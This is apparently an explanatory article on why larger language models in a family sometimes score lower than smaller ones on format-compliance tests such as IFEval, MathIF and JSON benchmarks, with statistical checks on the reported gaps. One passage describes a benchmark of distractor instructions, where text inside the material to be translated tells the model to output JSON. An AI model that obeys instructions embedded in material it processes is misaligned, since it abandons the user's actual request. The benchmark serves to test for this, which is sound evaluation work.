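# Why larger language models sometimes follow formatting instructions worse than smaller models of the same family

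## What does it mean for a larger model to follow a format worse?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Its size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes under one name. For example, the Qwen3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranges from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The larger of two models in a family costs more to run and is usually more capable, including at following instructions. But in some tests, the larger model follows a requested output format less often than the smaller one, or keeps doing something the prompt told it to stop doing.

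### How siblings come about

Developers train a model in two stages. The first is pretraining, which *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes as next-token prediction on large collections of text, mostly from the internet. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

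Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, write it, for a response of N tokens, as

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token j | the prompt and all earlier tokens) )

If a model gives each token in the response a probability of one quarter, its perplexity on the response is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means that the model gives the response a higher average probability per token.

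A model's expectations depend on its data mixture, meaning the kinds of text in its training set (web pages, program code, books and so on) and their proportions. A mixture heavy in programming documentation would give a model many examples of how programmers usually format data. A model's prior is what it expects from training alone, before the prompt's instruction is taken into account.

After pretraining, a model mostly just continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. One common step is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on many instructions paired with good responses. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

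Models in the same family share a developer, a name and largely the same training recipe, but they may differ in more than size. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared four sizes of Google's PaLM. Three came from the original release, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The fourth had 1 billion parameters and followed the same training protocol, but was trained on only 40 billion tokens. The largest model has 540 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its pretraining took more than ten thousand times as much computation because it was also trained on far more text.

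Models in the same family can also differ in internal design. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests both dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every token, and mixture-of-experts ones, which use only some. The name 235B-A22B means 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active for any one token. Developers may also use different data mixtures or post-training for different sizes. So when a larger model does worse than a smaller one in its family, size is only one possible cause.

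### One prompt, four outputs

Format compliance is whether an output has the form the prompt asked for, regardless of whether its content is right. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and adds, "Reply with only a JSON object holding the key city." JSON is a plain-text notation that programs use to exchange data, with names and values inside curly brackets. Four possible outputs illustrate format compliance.

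| Output | Content | Format, strict | Format, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"city": "Paris"}` | right | pass | pass |
| The capital of France is Paris. | right | fail | fail |
| `{"city": "Lyon"}` | wrong | pass | pass |
| `{"city": "Paris"}` inside a markdown code fence | right | fail | pass |

Strict scoring checks the raw output, while loose scoring first removes harmless extras, such as an opening line or a Markdown fence (a line of three backticks above and below a passage that marks it as code). *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after the words "Sure, here is the answer:", which fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring.

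Whether a code fence around JSON counts as a failure depends on how the output is used. A person reading the answer in a chat window would hardly notice the fence, but a program that passes the output straight to a JSON parser gets an error. LangChain's *JSON_FORMAT_INSTRUCTIONS*, a stock prompt in a software library for building on language models, explicitly forbids code fences. Other developers write software that tolerates them. *IDEAL-Bench* (2026), a test of how models reason about room layouts, trims blank space, then strips any fence, then looks for the first complete pair of curly brackets in the surrounding prose, and as a last resort closes brackets that a cut-off output left open. It stops at the first step that yields valid JSON. Under those rules, a fenced object or one in the middle of a chatty paragraph is as acceptable as a bare one.

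The choice of scorer can determine whether a larger model appears to follow a format worse than a smaller one in the same family. Suppose the larger model always puts `{"city": "Paris"}` in a code fence and the smaller model always writes it bare. A strict scorer fails the larger model every time and passes the smaller one, while a lenient scorer accepts both and finds no difference. Both results are accurate, but they measure different things. A fault in answer extraction, the step in which a scoring program finds the answer inside an output, can add a further gap between the models.

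### How IFEval scores instructions

Most of the numbers that developers publish on this subject come from IFEval, a test built at Google and introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). A short program can count a response's words, but nobody can say for certain whether the response is written "with a funny tone", so IFEval uses only instructions that a program can check. Zhou and colleagues call these "verifiable instructions", though "verifiable constraint" is now the more usual term. There are 25 types. Some concern layout, such as an exact number of bullet points, a title in double angular brackets, or output entirely in JSON. Others set a length, require or forbid certain words, specify the language, require all capitals or all lowercase, ban commas, or specify the closing phrase.

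The test has 541 prompts. To make them, the team added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations (such as five paragraphs in under twenty words) and vary the wording, then checked and edited the results by hand. Varying the wording helps avoid rewarding a model that can follow only one phrasing of an instruction.

IFEval does not check whether a response's content is correct. For example, one prompt in the paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but it would still meet the limit with a different name, city and year.

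The loose rule works by brute force. The scoring program has three ways of altering a response: take out the asterisks that markdown uses for bold and italics, drop the first line, drop the last line. It applies them singly, in pairs and all together, which with the untouched response makes eight versions. If any version satisfies the constraint, the response passes:

followed_loose(response) = true if followed(version t of the response) is true for at least one t from 1 to 8

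If the fence around the answer about Paris is on lines of its own, dropping the first and last lines leaves the bare object, which passes. If "Sure, here it is:" comes above the fence, the same two cuts remove the greeting and the closing backticks but leave the opening ones, so these rules alone would not make the answer pass. Loose scoring can also pass a response that should fail. For example, a response that runs over its word limit may pass once the program cuts its first line, so Zhou and colleagues keep the strict score and offer the loose one as a complement. Some of their JSON prompts expressly permit markdown ticks, and one asks for them, so a fence doesn't violate the instructions on those prompts.

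The score also depends on whether it counts individual constraints or whole prompts. One of the prompts asks for a rap about getting babies to sleep through the night, with a title in double angular brackets, at least two highlighted sections and a postscript that starts with "P.P.S". If a response has the title and the highlights but no postscript, it meets two of the three constraints for instruction-level accuracy. It fails on prompt-level accuracy, which counts a prompt only if the response meets every constraint in it. Two ways of counting and two degrees of strictness make four scores, and the first published results show how much they differ. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other four.

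| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Instruction-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89 | 83.57 | 79.30 | 85.37 | 81.28 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07 | 55.76 | 46.95 | 59.11 | 51.22 |

People quote all of these as "the IFEval score". The paper on thinking intervention reports only prompt-level strict accuracy, while *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese model family, reports the average of the four. PaLM 2 S scores eight points higher on the average than on prompt-level strict accuracy. A gap of two or three points between models of the same family can't be interpreted until it is clear that both figures are the same kind of score. There is also less room for such gaps now that models with as few as two billion parameters have passed 80% on the test.

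### Larger by which measure, worse along which curve

"Larger" usually means having more parameters. It can also mean having used more training compute, the total arithmetic done in training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. McKenzie and colleagues measured size by compute in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which bigger models do worse. By that measure, a model halfway through its training is smaller than the same model at the end.

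Parameter count and training compute can rank two models differently. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has 70 billion, but by the figures that Wei and colleagues give, Chinchilla took slightly more compute to train (563 zettaFLOPs against 546, a zettaFLOP being 10²¹ arithmetic operations). These two models belong to different families, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that compute can mislead in comparisons across families, because each family has its own ratio of parameters to data. Within a family the two rankings mostly agree, though mixture-of-experts models can be exceptions. Qwen3's 30B-A3B has more parameters than a dense 14-billion-parameter model but uses about a fifth as many on each token.

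Inverse scaling is a fall in performance on a task as models get larger or train with more compute. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls and then recovers at still greater scale. In inverted-U scaling, it rises and then falls. Telling these patterns apart requires testing several model sizes over a wide range. A lower score for the larger of two models in a family is consistent with all three patterns, and also with scores that vary without any trend, so most two-model comparisons don't justify the term "inverse scaling".

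*Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses the phrase in a different sense, for accuracy that falls as a model's written-out reasoning gets longer. Its experiment generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the short and long ones. The comparison did not involve model size.

### Failures that get run together

People say a larger model "ignored the instruction" in at least three situations, only one of which is a format failure in the ordinary sense.

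Following a format worse can mean breaking a format the user stated. For example, the user asks for bare JSON and the model wraps it in a code fence, or the user forbids commas and the model uses them. IFEval measures this kind of failure.

A model can also write familiar text instead of the text it was asked for. In Resisting Correction, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the prompt asks the model to repeat its input and gives two examples of sentences repeated word for word. The next sentence contains a misspelling, "prios" for "priors", and the scorer compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two spellings. The correct answer is "prios", even though "priors" is the more familiar spelling. The right and wrong answers have the same layout and differ only in spelling.

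In the last situation, the model follows an instruction that isn't part of the user's request. For example, a user asks for a translation of a document that happens to contain the words "Output as JSON". Su and colleagues call such text a distractor instruction because it looks like an instruction but belongs to the material the model was asked to process. In their test, a model passes only if it completes the user's task without following any of the distractor instructions. Returning JSON would therefore fail, although it would be correct if the user had asked for it.

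Whether a required format makes a model's reasoning less accurate is another question. Fan (2026) found in *Capacity, Not Format* that answering hard mathematics problems in JSON lowered the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 36 percentage points but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a higher tier of the same family.

None of the obvious candidate causes explains all three failures. A strong prior easily explains "priors", and it also explains the code fence if the training text mostly showed JSON that way. Over-readiness to obey explains the stray note but is a poor explanation of the fence, since a model that adds a fence when asked for "only a JSON object" is obeying too little. Larger models in a family could therefore be worse at ignoring stray notes yet score higher on IFEval, and a result about one failure is weak evidence about another.

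## In which model families has the larger model scored lower on format tests?

In most families and on most tests, the larger model follows formats better, often by a wide margin. Where it does worse, the gap is usually a point or two, and both models score well. Qwen3 is the big exception. On MathIF, a test for reasoning models, its 14-billion-parameter model scored almost seven points higher than its 32-billion model, and its 4-billion model scored six points higher than its 8-billion model.

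### Maths problems with formatting rules attached

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MathIF test for models that write out long working before they answer. Developers train such models heavily on maths, so a low score on a general test like IFEval might come from unfamiliar subject matter. MathIF therefore contains only maths problems. Of its 420 problems, 360 come from four collections, 90 from each, which range from primary-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions. The other 60 are all the problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American competition.

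The team attached one, two or three constraints to each problem, with a third of the problems getting each number. The constraints came from a list of 15, all of which a Python program can check. Some limit the length ("Answer with less than 500 words"). Others require an answer in Chinese, a particular keyword, no capital letters, no commas, or exactly three bullet points. A few govern how the response starts or ends. For example, the model may have to repeat the request word for word before answering, or put its whole response in double quotation marks. The team removed incompatible combinations by hand, then sampled from the rest at random.

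MathIF has two compliance scores. Hard accuracy works like IFEval's prompt-level score: a problem counts only if the response meets every constraint. Soft accuracy is the share of a problem's constraints that the response meets, averaged over all the problems. A separate check compares the final answer with the right one, whether or not the response kept to the constraints. These are the percentages for Qwen3:

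| Qwen3 model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Right answers, no constraints | Right answers, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.86 | 50.44 | 40.95 | 32.14 |
| 1.7B | 30.24 | 50.24 | 62.38 | 51.19 |
| 4B | 44.05 | 61.43 | 68.10 | 58.57 |
| 8B | 37.86 | 57.34 | 69.52 | 66.43 |
| 14B | 50.71 | 67.06 | 71.43 | 64.29 |
| 32B | 43.81 | 62.82 | 72.62 | 70.00 |

Maths performance without constraints improves with each increase in model size, but compliance goes up, down, up and down again. The 4B model beats the 32B model by one problem (185 against 184). Compliance still tends to rise with size, as the larger model has the higher hard accuracy in 12 of the 15 possible pairs among the six sizes.

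In the last two columns, adding constraints lowered mathematical accuracy by about ten points for the 4B model and seven for the 14B, but by only about three each for the 8B and 32B. So the two models that complied less than their size would suggest also lost the least accuracy. They may have tended to concentrate on the problem and neglect the formatting, but this pattern covers only four models, and other explanations could fit it too.

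Fu and colleagues tested 23 models in all, and Qwen3-14B came top with barely half the problems. In the other series with more than one size, the larger model always had the higher hard accuracy:

| Series | Hard accuracy by size (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B 17.14; 7B 26.43; 14B 39.28; 32B 42.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 8B 22.14; 70B 41.43 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 7B 13.57; 32B 15.47 |
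| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B 7.62; 7B 9.05 |

The top row is the most useful comparison. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the models in that row by training existing Qwen models on reasoning that its R1 model wrote. They come in 14B and 32B sizes, as Qwen3 does, but the 32B model scores three points higher than the 14B, so parameter count alone doesn't explain Qwen3-32B's lower score. Fu and colleagues conclude that compliance depends on a model's design as well as its size, and they ran further experiments on training and response length.

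### What developers report on IFEval

IFEval scores are available for many more families. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) provides the figures below for Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and Alibaba also reported the Qwen3 figures. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers two generations of its open Gemma models, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers the newest. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table leaves out mixture-of-experts models because their size can be counted in more than one way.

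| Family | IFEval by size (%) | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.5B 14.6; 1.5B 29.0; 7B 54.7; 72B 77.6 | none |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B 27.9; 1.5B 42.5; 3B 58.2; 7B 71.2; 14B 81.0; 32B 79.5; 72B 84.1 | 14B to 32B, 1.5 points |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.6B 59.2; 1.7B 72.5; 4B 81.9; 8B 85.0; 14B 85.4; 32B 85.0 | 14B to 32B, 0.4 |
| Qwen3, not thinking | 0.6B 54.5; 1.7B 68.2; 4B 81.2; 8B 83.0; 14B 84.8; 32B 83.2 | 14B to 32B, 1.6 |
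| Llama 3.1 | 8B 75.9; 70B 83.6; 405B 86.0 | none |
| Gemma 2 | 2B 80.4; 9B 88.4; 27B 91.1 | none |
| Gemma 3 | 1B 80.2; 4B 90.2; 12B 88.9; 27B 90.4 | 4B to 12B, 1.3 |
| Gemma 4, thinking | E2B 94.6; E4B 96.7; 12B 97.2; 31B 98.9 | none |

These scores can only be compared within a row. Alibaba uses prompt-level strict accuracy, the harshest of IFEval's four scores. Google calls its metric "accuracy" without specifying further. The two companies' figures for the same model can differ widely. For example, Gemma 2 2B scores 80.4 in Google's table and 51.0 in Alibaba's.

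The table has 29 comparisons between a model and the next larger one in its family. The larger model scores lower in four of them, by at most 1.6 points, and in all four the smaller model already scores above 80. Among the small models, doubling or tripling the size often adds ten points or more, which is too much for chance to plausibly hide. When scores are already high, the gains shrink to a point or two, so a little chance variation can reverse the order of two adjacent sizes.

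Alibaba's three drops could plausibly be luck. On IFEval's 541 prompts, the gap between two models scoring 80% to 85% has a standard error of a little over two points (the calculation is below), and each drop is smaller than that. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), four versions of Qwen2.5-7B were fine-tuned on the same 15,011 examples but differed in how they learned to predict several tokens at once. They scored between 69.3% and 72.5%, a spread of about three points among models of the same size.

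The drop from Qwen2.5 14B to 32B also disappears on other tests. Alibaba's in-house score for instruction following rises from 74.2 to 76.8 in English and from 26.9 to 32.6 in Chinese, and the score on a multilingual version of IFEval rises from 77.1 to 82.7. If the larger model really were worse at following instructions, at least one of these scores should have fallen.

Qwen3's flagship, the mixture-of-experts model 235B-A22B, scored 83.4% on IFEval in thinking mode. The 8B, 14B and 32B models all scored higher, and 30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, scored three points higher. That three-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Without thinking, the flagship tied with the 32B model at 83.2%.

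IFEval is now nearly useless for ranking the best models. Every Gemma 4 model scores above 94%, including the smallest. A newer test, IFBench, uses the same kind of program-checked constraints but different ones, because models had become too well adapted to the old ones. It spreads the Gemma 4 family out much more:

| Gemma 4 model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 94.6 | 38 |
| E4B | 96.7 | 44 |
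| 12B | 97.2 | 74 |
| 26B-A4B | 98.5 | 72 |
| 31B | 98.9 | 76 |

The only reversal here is the drop from 74 for the 12B model to 72 for 26B-A4B. Even on a test with as many prompts as IFEval, a two-point gap at that level would be less than one standard error. Whether 26B-A4B is the larger model is also questionable, since it has more than twice as many total parameters as the 12B model but uses about a third as many on each token. The 30-point jump from E4B to 12B is more important. Size makes a large difference on constraints that the models have had less training on, at least up to the middle of the size range.

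### JSON output

Larger models also mostly score higher than smaller ones in the same family on tests that ask only for valid JSON. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B gave its answer in the right format 1.5% of the time, while every model above 4 billion parameters did so at least 93.9% of the time.

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) tests models as planners for simulated robots, which need instructions in JSON. It counts format errors per trajectory (one attempt at a task) in two environments, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat.

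| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 8.04 | 4.40 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 2.46 | 1.74 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 1.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 1.61 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 1.80 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Llama 90B makes slightly more errors than Llama 11B in EB-ALFRED, the only one of the ten size comparisons in which the larger model does worse. In EB-Habitat, the 90B model makes almost no errors, while the 11B model makes more than one per attempt. A general tendency to avoid writing JSON would have raised the 90B model's error count in both.

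Size still doesn't guarantee good formatting. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) had models extract findings from research papers and checked the raw output before any repairs. When the models handled one paper at a time, a 9B Qwen model broke the format in 65% of outputs and a 122B one in 42%. The usual mistake was to put the answers under the wrong name, such as "result" when the prompt had asked for "answers". Gemma 4 31B, a quarter of the size of the larger Qwen, made no format errors, so model family apparently mattered more than size.

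The distinction between models of the same family and models of different families matters for the boldest claim in this area, that model size does not predict structured output quality. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) lists this among its findings from tests of 21 models with between 8 and 358 billion parameters. Each prompt contains source material, a question and a schema, which specifies the fields that the JSON must have and the type of each. The sources are 5,000 sets of text passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings. The models receive all of them as text, so that the scores don't depend on how well they process images or audio.

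The evidence for the finding is two comparisons. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, narrowly beat GPT-5 (0.798 to 0.795), and the 8-billion-parameter Schematron beat the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS (0.754 to 0.693). Both comparisons are between models from different families, with different developers, data and training. They show that a buyer shouldn't choose a model by size alone, but not what happens when a developer makes its own model larger.

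They are also scores for value accuracy, the share of fields whose content exactly matches the right answer. "United States" scores nothing if the answer is "American". The measure is not purely about content, because a response that fails the schema gets zero for all its values. The benchmark's pure format measure is its JSON pass rate, the share of responses that are valid JSON and fit the schema. Two pairs of siblings among the 21 models allow a fairer test:

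| Model | Pass rate: text | Scans | Meetings | Value accuracy: text | Scans | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.988 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.982 | 0.907 | 0.983 | 0.811 | 0.552 | 0.217 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.977 | 0.910 | 0.886 | 0.779 | 0.484 | 0.150 |
| GPT-5 | 0.988 | 0.932 | 0.913 | 0.795 | 0.526 | 0.188 |

The larger sibling fills in the values more accurately in all six comparisons, but it scores higher on format in only four. Both exceptions are in Qwen3. On meetings, the larger model fails on about one more transcript out of 115. On text, it fails on roughly six more records per thousand. That difference is very small, but 5,000 records are enough to detect it. At about two and a half standard errors, it is better established than any difference in the IFEval table.

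Other evidence that size doesn't matter also compares models from different families. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) asked several models to classify about 65,000 software packages and reply in JSON. The smallest, Phi, gave 72 invalid responses, and the largest, GPT4All, an unrelated model, gave 1,137. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that GPT-4o wrapped its JSON in markdown fences, as Gemma 2 9B did, and so scored 0% on a set of maths problems. When the prompt forbade fences, GPT-4o scored 95%. The paper concludes that the fences are a default of particular models and have nothing to do with size. The result shows that a large model can add fences by default, but comparing two models from different companies can't show whether larger models within a family do so more or less often.

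*CosFly* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training drones to follow people, fine-tuned the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3.5 to explain flight decisions in JSON. On 10,000 test cases, the 2B model produced no malformed outputs and the 4B model produced one. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but *CosFly* treats it as a real advantage of the smaller model and credits it with removing the need for code that catches and retries bad outputs.

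But if both models fail at the same low rate and only one failure occurs, there is a 50% chance that it comes from the larger model. The 2B model's record of no failures in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, so anyone running it on millions of images should keep the retry code. The 4B model made slightly better flight decisions (70.1% correct against 68.7%), which is a better reason to choose between them than a single formatting failure.

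### How much of the 14B–32B gap could be luck?

Qwen3-14B met every constraint on 213 of MathIF's 420 problems and Qwen3-32B on 184. That is a gap of 29 problems, or 6.9 percentage points. With a different 420 problems, or the same ones run again, the scores would have come out somewhat differently. The standard error measures how far a result typically moves for such reasons. For the gap between two proportions p₁ and p₂, each based on n independent trials, it is

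SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

= √( 0.507 × 0.493/420 + 0.438 × 0.562/420 )

≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The gap is therefore about two standard errors. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that wide in either direction would turn up about 4.5% of the time, just under the conventional 5% limit. The 6.2-point gap between the 4B and 8B models is 1.8 standard errors, which is too small to meet that limit.

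This calculation treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same 420 problems, some of which are easier for everyone. Fu and colleagues found that compliance was clearly higher on the GSM8K problems than on the AIME ones, for example. A paired test takes advantage of that. The standard one, McNemar's test, ignores every problem on which both models pass or both fail, and looks only at those where they differ. Let b be the number that only the 14B model passes, and c the number that only the 32B model passes. Then

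z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where z is the gap in standard errors. The totals fix b − c at 29, but b + c depends on how much the two models' successes overlap. If the successes were unrelated, the models would differ on about 210 problems and z would be 2.0, as before. If they differed on only 129 (79 one way and 50 the other), z would be about 2.6. The same gap becomes stronger evidence because less of the variation comes from the problems themselves. *When Correct Isn't Usable* applies this test to prompting methods for JSON, and the same method would work for siblings.

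A worse problem is that nobody picked this pair in advance, and it attracts attention because it shows the widest fall in the results. MathIF has 11 steps between neighbouring sizes across its five series. If the neighbours were really equal at every step, and the steps were independent, there would still be about a 22% chance that at least one showed a fall of two standard errors or more. Qwen3-14B also has the highest score of the 23 models, and the top score in a long list usually reflects some good luck as well as ability.

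The Bonferroni correction, a crude adjustment, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 15 possible pairs in Qwen3, z would have to reach about 2.9. The 14B–32B gap would reach that only if the two models differed on 97 problems or fewer. This is possible, since models from the same family may fail on similar problems, but the total scores don't show how many problems they differed on.

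Another way to check a hand-picked pair is to compare the two models on tests that weren't used to pick them. Alibaba's own results include two such tests, IFEval and Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to several languages and multi-turn conversations.

| Test (%) | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, hard accuracy | 44.1 | 37.9 | 50.7 | 43.8 |
| IFEval, thinking | 81.9 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
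| IFEval, not thinking | 81.2 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF, thinking | 66.3 | 71.2 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| Multi-IF, not thinking | 61.3 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 70.7 |

Only one of the two reversals also appears in Alibaba's four rows. The 8B model beats the 4B model in all four, by up to eight points, so its lower score on MathIF is due either to luck or to something peculiar to constraints on maths problems. The 14B model beats the 32B model in all four, but never by more than 2.2 points, and the rows are not independent because they involve the same models and closely related tests. Qwen3-32B is probably slightly worse than the 14B model at following constraints, and the gap on MathIF probably overstates the difference.

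## Could chance or the scoring program produce the gap?

Yes, and the gap can be much wider than the few points that sampling error could put between most models of the same family. This can happen when a researcher picks the questions after seeing which models got them right, or when a scoring program marks a right answer wrong because it can't find it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) has both problems. It reports that large models lose to small ones on some questions because they write too much, and that telling them to be brief largely fixes this.

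### The brevity study

Hakim tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 questions from five standard tests. Three of the tests are multiple-choice: ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU-STEM (harder science and maths). BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K is the set of primary-school word problems that MathIF also uses. Every model got the same prompts and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

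Hakim classed models of up to 10 billion parameters as small and those of 70 billion or more as large, excluding those in between. A question counted as showing inverse scaling if the small models' average accuracy on it was more than five points above the large models'. 115 questions (7.7%) met this threshold, and the small models led on them by an average of 28.4 points.

Hakim then tested three small and four large models on those 115 questions under three prompts. The control prompt was the original, the "brief" prompt asked for a short response, and the "direct" prompt asked for the answer alone.

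| Prompt | Small models (%) | Large models (%) | Small models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4 | 40.2 | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| Direct | 69.5 | 61.7 | 7.8 |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. The large models' median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78, so they followed the instruction. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM they overtook the small models. Hakim concludes that large models have abilities that ordinary prompts hide.

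### Choosing questions by their results

Hakim chose the questions on which small models led, so their average lead on those questions had to be positive. The 28.4-point lead therefore isn't evidence that small models are better at anything. For the same reason, it means little that the difference on these questions is statistically significant, or that accuracy on them falls as model size rises.

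A made-up example shows how large a lead this kind of selection can create. Suppose that 10 small models and 4 large ones each have an independent 80% chance of getting any question right, so that size makes no difference at all. The small models will still lead by more than five points on many questions:

| Large models right | Chance of this | Small models that must be right | Chance of that | Chance of both |
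|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 41.0% | impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 4 | 41.0% | at least 9 of 10 | 37.6% | 15.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 15.4% | at least 6 of 10 | 96.7% | 14.9% |
| 1 of 4 | 2.6% | at least 4 of 10 | 99.9% | 2.6% |
| 0 of 4 | 0.2% | at least 1 of 10 | nearly 100% | 0.2% |

The last column adds up to about 33% of the questions. On these, the small models lead by an average of 27 points, close to Hakim's 28.4. The five-point threshold does little to prevent this, since one wrong answer from one of four large models lowers their average by 25 points. Hakim also excluded questions that at least 90% of the models got right, but doing so in this example would lower the share only from 33% to 29%.

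Real questions differ in difficulty, and models tend to get the same ones right, so chance produces fewer reversals than in the example. The 7.7% is indeed far below 33%. Some of the 115 questions may really be harder for large models, but a lead of that size on questions chosen this way doesn't need a special explanation.

Selection could also explain part of the gain from the brief prompt. In the example, the large models get only 59% of the selected questions right and the small ones get 86%, although all of them have a true accuracy of 80%. If a new prompt made every model answer afresh, both groups would return to 80%, so the large models would gain 21 points and the small ones would lose 6. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, therefore predicts a big gain for the large models and a small loss for the small ones. It can even put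 the large models ahead if they are better on the test as a whole. This contradicts Hakim's argument that both groups' accuracy would have changed by similar amounts if verbosity were not the cause.

It is hard to say how much of the 26.3 points comes from this. A model's answers under two prompts are usually related, which weakens the effect. Two of the four large models in the second experiment, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were also below Hakim's own threshold for "large", so their answers should not have affected which questions were chosen. But Hakim chose the large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overthinking, so the models were also selected on the outcome. Hakim acknowledges this and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

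The paper's model counts are also inconsistent. The text describes 10 small and 11 large models, but the list of all 31 models contains 19 small and 4 large ones by the same size limits. All four large models are Llama models from Meta, so the study mostly compares large Llama models with small models from many families. Hakim reports that larger models also did worse within the Llama and Qwen families, but that comparison uses the same selected questions.

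The paper also describes GSM8K's inverse problems, 13 out of 300, as concentrated within the first 13 items. If this means that they were the first 13 in the test, the odds of that happening by chance are below one in a billion billion, and something probably went wrong at the start of the run. The chart may instead just show those problems first, which would be harmless. The answers to the individual questions would show which explanation is right.

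In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) developed a sound method for finding items on which small models beat large ones. They used BERT, an older kind of language model, which they trained to classify text. Two copies of the same size, fine-tuned with different random seeds, disagreed on about 8% of items, although their overall accuracy differed by 0.1 points. A single small model will therefore beat a single large one on many items by chance.

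To measure that luck, they pretrained ten models of each size. They compared the ten small ones with the ten large ones, then repeated the comparison with two mixed groups, each containing five small and five large models. Size can't explain a difference between the mixed groups, so any difference there is noise. For any chosen margin t, they showed that, on average,

share of items where large models are truly worse ≥ share where they trail by at least t − share where one mixed group trails the other by at least t

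On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest BERT trailed the smallest by at least 40 points on 4.22% of items. The mixed groups differed that much on only 0.35%, so chance doesn't account for about 3.9% of items. Some of those items had wrong or debatable labels, but others were sound. Small models therefore do beat large ones on some questions, even when the model only picks a label and there is no written answer to score incorrectly.

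### Answers the program couldn't find

In Hakim's study, the control prompt for multiple-choice questions consisted of the word "Question:", the question and the word "Answer:". It didn't ask for a letter, but the scoring program looked for one from A to D and counted the response as wrong if it found none. A model that answered "evaporation" instead of "B" could lose the point. The brief prompt asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation", so it changed the form of the answer as well as its length.

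The results for the separate tests suggest that the form mattered:

| Test | Inverse problems | Small models' lead, control | Small models' lead, brief | Did the control prompt state an answer form? | Did the brief prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 | no | yes, a letter |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 | no | yes, a letter |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 | no | yes, a letter |
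| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 | no | no |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 | yes, "Yes" or "No" | yes, "Yes" or "No" |

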